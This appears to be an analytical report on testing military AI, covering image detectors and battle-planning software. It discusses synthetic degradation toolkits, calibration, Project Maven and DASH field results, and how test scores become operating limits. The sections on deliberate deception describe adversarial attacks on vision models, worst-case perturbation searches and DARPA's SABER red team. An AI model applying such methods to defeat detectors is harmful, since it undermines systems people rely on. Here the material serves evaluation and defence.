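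Darkening a daylight picture does not reproduce this effect. The toolkit also has a brightness setting, and OpenTeams' *NRTK Tutorial* explains that a factor of 0.5 halves the image's brightness. This reduces signal and noise together and leaves their ratio almost unchanged, so a detector could do well on the darkened picture and fail at dusk.

Physical units also let outsiders spot implausible settings, which a label such as "severity 1 of 5" would hide. Kitware illustrates "light" read noise with 500,000 electrons, although a pixel holds only 100,000 by default. The picture shows what read noise looks like, but a series of tests starting at that level would not describe a working camera.

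The toolkit's haze factor has no units. In NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, Kitware says that the simulation does not attempt full atmospheric physics. It suits quick screening, but a commander could not use a haze factor of 1.5 as an operating limit, because weather reports do not give haze factors. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which concerns software that lets robots navigate by camera, argues that testers should set fog in metres of visibility and rain in millimetres per hour.

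Physical units help only if test settings are converted to them correctly. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of driving models, equates a scattering coefficient of 0.3 with visibility of about 500 metres and one of 0.7 with about 100 metres. In the usual model of fog, the fraction of an object's light that gets through a distance d is e^(−kd), where k is the scattering coefficient, so visibility is inversely proportional to k. If 0.3 corresponds to 500 metres, 0.7 should correspond to about 214 metres, not 100.

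### What the toolkit's developers claim

According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), Kitware had verified by February 2026 that the software computes what it should, gives the same output each time, rejects settings outside the permitted range and works with other JATIC tools. Comparison with real degraded images and independent validation were still in progress, so Kitware had not yet shown that a detector loses as much accuracy in artificial haze as in real haze.

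On its validation page, Kitware recommends the toolkit for early screening, comparing models and finding likely failures. It rules out using the results as the only validation of a model, for regulatory certification or for "precise predictions of real-world performance". The company is less careful in its teaching and marketing. The haze tutorial casts the reader as an engineer "responsible for certifying" a detector for a drone. *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a Kitware blog post promoting the tutorial, says engineers can "identify boundaries of reliable model performance". The validation page is the better guide, since a finding about haze factor 1.5 from a single photograph cannot establish such boundaries.

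It is hard to show that synthetic images are realistic, even when they depict ordinary weather. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues at the British company Advai compared six ways of adding fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars on clear days. Three AI models judged whether each result looked real and kept the original scene intact. They accepted images from the best generative editor about 3.6 times as often as those from the best rule-based library. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, and night was difficult. The models also rejected some real photographs of bad weather.

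Generated fog might look real to all three judges but still be a poor test if it leaves intact the faint edges that the detector depends on. A more direct check would run the detector in real and simulated fog of the same visibility and compare how much its performance drops in each. Ruck and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated snow and fog affected object detection much as real weather did, so close agreement is possible, at least for some methods and conditions.

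### Satellite and thermal imagery

Tests on overhead imagery show how faults interact. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) examines what image quality a ship detector on board a satellite needs. The researchers lowered the resolution of 47 scenes containing more than 24,000 labelled ships, added blur and noise, and tested three small detectors. When each pixel covered two metres instead of one, average precision fell by 3.9 to 7.8 percentage points. Moderate blur or noise alone often made little difference. Severe blur and severe noise together did more damage than either alone, for every detector at both resolutions, which testing one fault at a time would not have revealed.

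Scores did not fall steadily as blur increased. At one metre per pixel, the score of one detector, YOLOv5s, fell from 0.412 with the sharpest images to 0.332 at a strong level of blur, rose to 0.348 at a stronger level, and fell to 0.327 at the strongest. The researchers trained each detector separately, and only once, for each level of blur, so they could not separate the effect of blur from chance variation in training.

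Training a detector afresh on worse pictures helps a satellite designer estimate how well one could work with a cheaper camera. It doesn't show a commander how a finished detector will perform when its pictures get worse. That detector's performance could well drop further, because it wasn't trained on such pictures.

Comparisons between finished models are easier to use. Davidson (2024), in *A comparative analysis of optical sensor*, tested four detectors for recognising targets from overhead. RT-DETR was more robust than the other three when pixels failed or had their brightness scaled at random, especially on large objects such as container ships. This is a reason to prefer it for a camera with ageing pixels, but the result does not show how often it would miss a ship when used with such a camera.

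Results for colour cameras may not apply to other sensors. NRTK assumes visible light by default, and Kitware warns that infrared and radar images need their own settings and that the toolkit lacks the full physics for all of them. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) describes a test for detectors that combine a colour camera with a thermal one. In one part, the researchers degrade one camera in steps while the other stays clean, which measures how well the thermal camera makes up for a failing colour camera. In the other, they degrade both at random. This part matters more to a crew that relies on a second sensor, because bad conditions may affect both. The researchers describe their faults as simulations, "not calibrated replicas of a specific sensor".

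Image filters cannot simulate some risks. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* includes clouds, shadows, glare and unfamiliar viewing angles, but lists no simulation for them. A photograph of a tank's side does not show its roof, so software that only alters the pixels cannot turn it into a view from above. In *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), leading models struggled to find buildings in satellite images taken at a slant and did poorly at angles absent from their training.

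### Tests against deliberate deception

An enemy can choose the change to an image that does the most harm. To measure how well a model withstands such changes, testers limit how much an image may change, search for the most damaging change within that limit, and calculate the share of images the model still gets right, called adversarial accuracy. Repeating the test with higher limits gives a curve much like the one from a haze sweep.

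A detector's worst-case accuracy can be far below its average accuracy. Suppose each test image shows a tank and can be changed slightly in 1,000 different ways, exactly one of which makes the detector miss the tank. The detector is right 99.9 per cent of the time if the changes happen at random, but never if an enemy can find the harmful change every time. The average helps a commander predict losses from weather and wear, while the worst case shows whether an enemy who studies the detector could defeat it.

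Adversarial accuracy is also only an upper bound on worst-case performance, because a better search might find a more harmful change. Average and worst-case effects can differ under natural conditions too. A hundred droplets may do little harm on average but hide the only tank when arranged in a particular way. The lens flare guide in NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE* reports both average and worst-case effects.

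McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, reduced the whole curve to one number. They work with the Air Force Research Laboratory, and reasoned that a classifier is useless once its accuracy falls below what the job requires. Their measure therefore adds up accuracy only until that point:

EVP = ∫₀ᴰ a(δ) dδ

Here a(δ) is the accuracy against an attack of strength δ, and D is the strength at which accuracy first drops below the chosen minimum. If the minimum is 80 per cent, a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time up to strength 1 and then falls sharply below that minimum scores 0.95, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time up to strength 2 scores 1.70. The second scores higher because the formula weights all strengths equally. A force that expects few attacks, all of them weak, might reasonably choose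 the first.

The minimum accuracy set for a test can change which defence looks best. Developers can harden a classifier by including attacked images in its training. McCoppin and colleagues found, on a standard collection of small photographs, that training on moderate attacks gave a better score than training on strong ones. Training on strong attacks reduced accuracy against weak attacks, and its gains came mostly where accuracy was already below their 70 per cent minimum.

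Such tests measure an attack's strength by how much it changes pixel values, which may have little to do with what an enemy can accomplish in the field. Most demonstrations have taken place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could inspect the model, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA has announced SABER, a 24-month programme to test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under more realistic attack, and is assembling a red team to play the enemy.

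The defence electronics association AFCEA describes a nine-month stage with four exercises, in which the organisers will set baseline measures for attackers and defenders. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems and expects it to consider several sensors at once. Laboratory results often mix a model's weakness with the attacker's inside knowledge, and varying the information should help to separate them.

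NRTK's developer, Kitware, is also taking part in SABER, under a two-year, $4 million contract announced in May that includes field tests (Kitware, 2026). Public announcements so far describe contracts and plans, not results. On its programme page, *SABER*, DARPA says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". A laboratory figure of 10 per cent adversarial accuracy therefore does not mean that an enemy would succeed nine times in ten.

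### Calibration under distribution shift

A sweep that plots only mAP can miss a change in what the confidence score on the operator's screen means, because mAP depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. If haze halved every score but the detector still reported the same boxes, mAP would not change, although a score of 0.91 would have dropped to about 0.46.

Engineers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort detections into bands by score, and in each band compare the average score with the share of detections that were correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each band:

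ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in band b, and N is the total across all bands. The hypothetical figures below use only two bands, but a real test might use ten or more.

| Conditions and band | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, high scores | 600 | 0.95 | 95% | 0 |
| Clear air, low scores | 400 | 0.70 | 70% | 0 |
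| Haze, high scores | 500 | 0.92 | 70% | 0.22 |
| Haze, low scores | 500 | 0.65 | 45% | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero in clear air to 0.21 in haze. The share of correct detections falls from 85 to 57.5 per cent, but the average confidence score falls only from 0.85 to about 0.79, so an operator watching the scores would see little sign of the drop in accuracy.

A model can give an unfamiliar picture a high score because of how it computes scores. A typical classifier adds up evidence for each label and converts the totals into scores that sum to one. With two labels, the score of the leading one is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin between the totals. If "tracked vehicle" leads "rock" by 2.3, its score is 0.91. The formula doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is, so a boulder that casts a hard, tank-like shadow can get the same 0.91 as a real tank.

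Training can make this worse. A common training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score the model gives the right label, so raising that score from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the penalty even though the model had already chosen the right label. Training does not penalize high scores on boulders if the training images contain no boulders. Haze often lowers the scores because it weakens the evidence for every label, but they may fall more slowly than accuracy.

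Testers can correct a score by calculation if only the proportion of targets has changed. If the scene looks different, they need labelled examples from the new conditions to rescale the scores.

A low ECE can also mislead. Suppose half of a detector's labels come from daylight and half from dusk, and all have a score of 0.80. If it is right 95 per cent of the time in daylight and 65 per cent at dusk, the calibration errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Testers therefore need to calculate the ECE separately for each condition and severity. Even then, it leaves out missed vehicles, which have no box and no score, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated on the few vehicles it finds in fog and still miss the rest.

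### From a severity curve to the field

The simplest use of a sweep is to choose the conditions for flight tests. If a detector loses half its score in light haze and almost nothing when the camera shakes, testers should schedule their next flights for hazy mornings. Kitware gives similar advice, and tells testers to present a bad result as "indicative of potential sensitivity" and not as proof that the system will fail in operation. A simulation that exaggerates haze may waste a few flights, but one that understates it could leave crews with a dangerous detector, so testers should not cancel flights because of a good simulated score.

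To calculate a failure rate for the coast, testers would have to weight the curve by how often each severity occurs there. They cannot do this because nobody has matched the haze factor to visibility. They would also need evidence that artificial haze degrades the detector's performance as much as real haze does.

Kitware acknowledges that applying effects one after another may not reproduce conditions in which they occur together, as blur and sensor noise do in a real camera. The results for ships suggest that effects can interact strongly, so separate curves for haze, noise and blur provide very little information about performance with a noisy camera on a hazy evening.

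Stored images also do not change in response to what the system does. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that camera disturbances often caused abrupt steering, so that even small average errors could make a car unstable. Tests on recorded data miss this because the next picture is the same wherever the car steers. The paper concludes that recorded and simulated tests are necessary but that only trials with real vehicles capture such effects. A drone crew may also react, either by descending below the haze for a clearer view or by watching the box on the screen and overlooking the vehicle beside it.

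## What field trials have shown

Field trials use real scenes, working crews or live opponents, so they can reveal failures that an image filter cannot produce. Few full test reports are public. The record is mostly officials' remarks, press reports and military press releases, nearly all of them American.

### A target recogniser at a new angle

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had performed well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set of data, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent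 confidence.

The public account rests on one general's remarks and doesn't say how many images were tested. If the program was right on 5 images out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. If it was right on 50 out of 200, the range narrows to between 19 and 32 per cent. Both ranges are far below 90 per cent, so even a small test would show serious overconfidence. But when an image contains several missiles, "accurate" could refer to the share of missiles the program found or the share of its labels that were right, and only the second can be compared with a confidence score.

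The new conditions changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all at once, so the article's phrase "subtle tweak" understates the difference. Two settings for each factor make eight combinations, and Simpson described results for two. Three more tests, each changing a different factor, would have shown how much each mattered by itself. Without them, nobody can write a sensible operating limit from this result, because it's unclear whether crews should avoid the second sensor, steep angles or crowded scenes.

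Simpson blamed the training data and said the Air Force should keep developing such programs. Makers of driverless cars can fix a similar weakness by collecting more pictures of streets. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images. The account is credible because officials have little reason to exaggerate a failure in their own service, but it covers only one experimental program from several years ago and gives no failure rate for target recognition in general.

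### Project Maven against human analysts

Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017. After a week, its software could identify people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle drones with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, gives a lower figure than the earlier one. It says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The system's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. The earlier figure and this one probably cover different models, sensors and objects, so the difference does not mean that Maven got worse after 2017.

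*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The Afghan figure presumably dates from before American forces left in August 2021, so it is a poor guide to the versions they used against Iran in 2026.

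A single overall score would hide this difference, just as an average over clear and hazy scenes would hide the difference between them. The background may not be the only cause of the drop, because clothing, vehicles, light and flying height can also differ between the two countries, and comparing the countries does not separate these effects.

Before deciding whether analysts should work without Maven, a commander needs to know how well the two perform together, which comparing them separately does not show. Suppose analysts find 84 per cent of targets, Maven finds 60 per cent, and each misses targets independently of the other. Both would miss 6.4 per cent of targets (0.16 × 0.40), so together they would find about 94 per cent. If Maven finds only targets that the analysts would have found anyway, the figure stays at 84 per cent. Testers could determine how much Maven adds by checking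 which targets each one missed. They would also have to count false alarms, because two sources usually produce more of them than one.

Crews may not use the software at all, however accurate it is. Maven's team put algorithms into service in Somalia by the end of 2017, but special operators found them useless and disconnected them, according to a Lawfare review of Manson's book. With a contractor's help, the operators later found that the models could sometimes be useful for detecting people and vehicles.

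A correct detection can also lead to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his account. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, which is what an accuracy test measures, but the dispute was over who was inside.

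Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia and reported that harm rose after its introduction. That does not show that Maven caused the rise. The number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without the software.

### Battle plans in the DASH experiments

Since 2025 the Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. They test software for air battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a mission. In each round, companies and a team of military programmers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools. Real crews then try the tools in a war where the aircraft, weapons and enemy are simulated. A larger event in May 2026, known as MASH, joined several tools.

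| Round | Task for the software | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Identify possible actions | Crews decided seven times faster | Errors on a par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 16 times faster | Errors on a par with humans; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tool 97% workable, humans 48% |
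| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three in sequence | Faster, with no overall figure | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Support a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | None | None |

In DASH 1, crews first worked through a scenario without the tools and then through a similar one with them. Henley's (2025) *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* reports that the software dealt with more than twice as many problems as the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. But every crew had already practised when it used the tools, which may explain some of the improvement in decision time. The Air Force could have separated the effect of the tools from that of practice by having half the crews start with the tools. In a separate exercise in June 2025, a Maven application made recommendations while crews worked out their own without relying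 on it, and testers compared them side by side, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation*.

### Where "400 times faster" came from

After DASH 2, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the staff took 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8, making the software 400 times faster. Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

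The official figure for speed is much lower. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, said that the software made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Claude's figures imply that the software finished its batch 120 times faster than the staff did, and neither account explains the difference. The lower figure may include the time crews spent reading the options and choosing one.

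If a battle manager needs one minute to check each machine plan, generating and checking ten plans takes about ten minutes and eight seconds. This cuts the software's speed advantage over staff from 400 times to about five, assuming that staff check their own plans as they write them.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported Claude's example of an unworkable plan, which chose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The word "hallucinations" in the headline is misleading in this case, because the software left out a relevant fact rather than inventing an answer. An omission like this is harder to spot, because the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it, and the plan looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't check the forecast. Claude said two weeks had not been long enough to build in all the necessary checks.

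One such fault can make many plans invalid. Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent, so at least two thirds of its errors had the same cause. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. The solutions to a problem are not independent trials, because the same fault can affect all of them. The software ranks its suggestions and no crew would read all 300, so the share of valid plans among the first few matters more to an operator than the average over 6,000.

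The Department of War's official account of DASH 2, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as on a par with human performance. That is compatible with Claude's remarks, since people make unworkable plans too. Without the human error rate, however, the comparison doesn't show whether the software plans well.

### When machine plans scored higher than human ones

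DASH 3 is the only round whose published figures show machine plans to be of higher quality than human plans. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for human plans. Six companies and one military team took part, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain.

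Henley's article, which comes from an Air Force public affairs office, does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", identify the judges, or give the number of plans they assessed. In ordinary usage, a plan is viable if the force has the fuel, weapons and time to carry it out, and tactically valid if it makes sense against the enemy. In DASH 1, the software's recommendations had to comply with constraints such as the rules of engagement, and DASH 3 may have used similar criteria. It is also unclear whether a plan that lacked one refuelling aircraft failed outright, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave a good starting point. Either some plans needed more work even after the judges had passed them, or Nguyen was describing the weaker tools.

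Not knowing how many plans the judges scored weakens the 97 per cent figure more than it weakens the comparison with 48 per cent. If the plans were independent, 29 good plans out of 30 would support a claim of only 85 per cent reliability, and 97 out of 100 would support about 92 per cent. The gap between 97 and 48 per cent is too wide to be due to chance unless the judges scored very few plans, or plans for very few separate problems.

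Comparing the best tool with typical human performance is less fair. If the other six tools averaged 40 per cent, the average for all seven would be 48 per cent, the same as for the crews. The winner's score may also be partly luck. If 85 per cent of each tool's plans were workable and the judges scored 30 independent plans from each, the top score would average about 93 per cent. A fresh test of the winning tool would remove this bias.

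Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems involving several services, with one hour to solve them under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Crews worked from about 20 pages of new material and unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The crews' 48 per cent therefore probably understates how well experienced staff plan familiar missions.

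The software received the same material, but the winning company's engineers had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form their program could use. A wartime headquarters may not have time for this. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

DASH 3 also could not show whether developers had stopped their tools from choosing infrared weapons when cloud would block the weapons' sensors. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves. A tool could respond correctly to a closed airfield and still choose the wrong weapon for cloudy conditions.

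Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13, each step was right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught the errors, only about 67 per cent of finished plans (0.97^13) would be error-free. The MASH event in May 2026 began to test such chains. Software from different companies identified objects, matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and generated courses of action. The public results concern speed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports one captain's statement that the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had another week of practice, which may explain some of the gain.

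Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the official account of the July 2026 round, gives no speed or quality figures. But software at the event measured each trial as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to crews and developers. The Air Force therefore has data that could answer some of these questions.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

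The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified so that experimental software could fly it. A safety pilot aboard can switch the software off. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, developers trained software controllers through trial and error in simulated dogfights and began flying them in the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's programme manager said in February 2023 that the first flights had met no major problems but the results had differed in some ways from simulation.

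The testers then widened the permitted envelope in stages. By September 2023 the aircraft was flying against a crewed F-16. The controllers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA said in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the software off during the dogfights.

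This approach works because testers can rank flight conditions by danger. They fly the safest first, compare the result with the prediction, and move closer or faster only if the two agree. Testers of an image detector usually have no such ranking.

The 21 test flights that DARPA counted between December 2022 and September 2023 do not establish a failure rate. Even if the pilot never had to take over, they would show only that reliability was at least 87 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. That calculation also assumes that the same controller flew every time, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The case for continuing rested mainly on proceeding in gradual steps and having a pilot aboard who could take over, so it would not automatically apply to an aircraft with nobody in it.

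The flights also don't show that the controllers would win in combat, because DARPA did not say which side won the dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it. Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’* that Kendall still argues that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. A demonstration of safe flight at close quarters is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

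### Separating the causes of failure

A system that did well in the laboratory can perform poorly in the field for several reasons, each with a different remedy. New training images may help with a steep camera angle but will not fix an incompatible data format. None of these trials completely isolates one cause.

| Possible cause | Closest public evidence | Why it does not isolate the cause |
|---|---|---|
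| Sensor and angle | Target recogniser right about 25% of the time | The number of missiles changed too |
| Terrain and weather | Maven models at 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines | Much else differs between the countries |
| Adversary adaptation | X-62A flights against a crewed F-16 | DARPA did not publish who won |
| Integration with other software | Winning DASH 3 tool had carefully prepared data | No published run of the same tool without that work |
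| User behaviour | Operators disconnected Maven in Somalia | The software may have performed badly as well |

Integration gets less attention than accuracy but may cause as many failures. During DASH 2, tools sometimes gave wrong results or failed to recognise a particular message, and companies struggled to combine different sources of data. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, listed incompatible data formats among his toughest problems. The National Academies committee cited Maven as evidence that testing a model inside a larger system is much harder than testing it alone.

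Testers could separate some of these causes by swapping one part at a time. If a detector fails in the field, they can run the same model on the recorded images in the laboratory. If it fails there too, the problem is in the images, because of the sensor, the angle or the weather. If it succeeds, the fault is probably in how the fielded system processes or delivers images. If the crew saw the right label on the screen and still made the wrong decision, testers should look at the display, the training and the crew's workload.

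Testers also need to compare users' decisions with how the tools perform, because people reject good tools as well as bad ones. The War Zone reports that in DARPA tests some years ago, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. To find out whether he was right, testers would have to run the assistant in a simulator from the moment he switched it off and see what it would have done. Nguyen's trust, by contrast, grew with use during DASH 3, which is encouraging only if the tools performed well enough to justify it.

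Adversary adaptation is the hardest cause to study because the opponent has to be free to learn. A scripted enemy who repeats the same attack in every run allows a clean comparison between tools, but never discovers that one of them ignores cloud. Ohlund said that the July 2026 experimentation focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and that this work would continue. To measure adaptation, the organisers would need to have the same opponents face the same version of a tool several times and report whether its results worsened from one round to the next.

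## How test results become operating limits

A test programme produces scores for a list of conditions, but a crew needs an instruction that fits on a card. Someone has to decide at what point performance is no longer good enough, how the crew will recognise that point, and what the crew should do when they reach it. This work can follow eight steps.

1. Set the requirement, such as finding at least 80 per cent of vehicles. Do this before looking at results, because a programme office that has seen the scores can pick a requirement the system already meets.
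2. Find the conditions that change performance. Severity sweeps suggest candidates, and flight trials confirm or rule them out.
3. Choose a cut-off, which is the worst tested condition in which the evidence still supports the requirement.
4. Add a margin for the gap between simulation and the field.
5. Express the limit in terms of something the operator can observe, such as reported visibility.
6. Attach an action. "Performance may degrade in haze" leaves the operator to work out what to do.
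7. Name the person who may override the limit.
8. Set an expiry date, because software, cameras and enemy equipment all change.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A force requires its drone's detector to find at least 80 per cent of the vehicles in view. Tests across a range of conditions suggest that haze affects detection most, so testers simulate several levels of haze, matched to measured visibility, and show the detector 200 separate vehicles at each level.

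| Visibility | Vehicles found | Score | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 180 of 200 | 90% | about 86% |
| 3 km | 166 of 200 | 83% | about 78% |

The score at 3 km is above 80 per cent, but it does not rule out a detector that falls short of the requirement, because one with a true rate of 79 per cent would score at least this high about 9 per cent of the time. At 5 km the lower bound is above the requirement, so the cut-off is 5 km. The testers cannot safely interpolate a result for 4 km and would have to test at that distance.

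The detector would have passed at 3 km if it had found 170 vehicles instead of 166. It would also have passed with the same 83 per cent score in a larger test, since 498 out of 600 gives a lower bound just above 80 per cent. It therefore failed partly because the test provided too little evidence, not only because of a weakness in the detector.

The testers should decide beforehand to start at the highest visibility, test progressively lower levels and stop at the first failure. This keeps the chance of approving a visibility that is too low at no more than 5 per cent, however many levels they test. If they tested ten levels and approved the lowest one that passed, they would be more likely to approve an inadequate level that had passed by luck.

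Flights on hazy mornings show that real haze lowers the score by at most four points more than simulated haze of the same visibility, so the margin is four points. Subtracting it from 86 leaves 82, so the limit stays at 5 km. If the gap were seven points, the result would be 79, and the limit would have to move to a higher visibility. The margin also rules out a 3 km limit, even with 600 simulated vehicles, because a larger simulation reduces chance error but not the difference between simulated and real haze.

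The crew's card might read:

> Version 4 of the vehicle detector may be used only in daylight. Users may rely on it to search an area only when reported visibility is 5 km or more. Below 5 km, or with no report in the past hour, they must treat an area without boxes as unsearched, search the video by eye and request radar. Only the mission commander may approve an exception, and must log the reason. This limit expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the software or camera changes.

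The action concerns areas without boxes because the requirement is about missed vehicles. The test did not measure how many boxes are wrong, so false alarms would need their own requirement and limit. Reported visibility only approximates what the camera can see, because weather stations usually measure it horizontally near the ground, while the drone looks down through the air at an angle.

Commanders may override the limit because they can weigh the risk of missing a vehicle against a delay to the mission. Testers can study the log of these overrides afterwards. If commanders override the limit on half of all missions, either the limit is too strict or the radar it depends on is rarely available.

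### When haze and viewing angle interact

The detector can perform poorly even when the crew obeys the limit. Suppose 180 of the 200 vehicles at 5 km in haze appeared at shallow viewing angles and 20 from almost directly above. The detector found 172 of the first group, or 96 per cent, but only 8 of the second, or 40 per cent. These add up to the 180 detections in the table. In clear air the detector found 19 of 20 vehicles from above, so neither haze nor a steep angle alone causes the low detection rate.

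A unit then flies over a town, where the camera has to point almost straight down because of tall buildings. Visibility is 5 km and the card allows the detector to be used, but the detector may miss more than half the vehicles. Twenty vehicles are too few to give a precise detection rate, but even an optimistic estimate based on 8 detections out of 20 is only about 64 per cent.

Testers could find the problem by reporting results for each combination of haze and angle, then running more trials at steep angles. If the new trials supported the figure, the card could require 10 km of visibility whenever the camera points more than 60 degrees below the horizon. But each pair of conditions could need its own exception, and the number of pairs rises from ten with five conditions to 45 with ten. A crew cannot check 45 exceptions during a mission, though software can if the drone records the relevant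 measurements.

### Boundaries from adversarial tests

Testers can search for ways to make the model fail and use those failures to set its operating limits, instead of starting with a list of likely conditions. The British government publishes a case study of this approach, Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*. The case study is the vendor's own account of its method and contains no results from a named system.

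Advai's testers look for failures a person could predict, such as trouble with skewed, foggy or rotated images, and use adversarial techniques to find failures caused by small, unexpected changes in the input. The points at which the model fails become its operational limits, which a named manager uses to decide where to deploy the system. The records of tests and use provide an audit trail.

The search can reveal conditions that nobody thought to put in a test plan. Turning those conditions into a limit for a crew is harder, because an adversarial failure may be caused by pixel changes that no operator could see. The case study does not explain how Advai does this.

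Advai acknowledges that its tests are not exhaustive, that they need experts and continual re-evaluation, and that the customer must decide how much risk to accept. Because the tests are not exhaustive, they may miss some conditions that cause failure, so Advai's claim that adversarial testing confirms "the precise conditions" in which a system will be unreliable seems too strong.

The company also warns that overly strict boundaries may inhibit a system's ability to learn and adapt. That concern applies to systems that learn during use. For a detector whose parameters are fixed before fielding, the more immediate problem is that crews cannot use it when it might have helped.

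### Where to put the limit

A limit can appear in a document, on a screen or in the software itself.

| Form | When someone encounters it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Before purchase or deployment | Room for test results and their context | The operator may never read it |
| Operating manual entry | During training and planning | Can state an action and who may override | The operator has to remember it |
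| On-screen warning | During the mission | Arrives when the condition occurs | Frequent warnings lose their effect |
| Automatic lockout | When the condition occurs | Does not depend on memory | May remove a useful tool in an emergency |

A model card is a short document in which developers state what a model is for, how they tested it, how it performed in different conditions and where it should not be used. Some official rules require one. The Department of Defense also recommends data cards, which record where the training and testing data came from. A planner could learn from a data card that nearly all the training images came from deserts, even if nobody had tested the model in a jungle.

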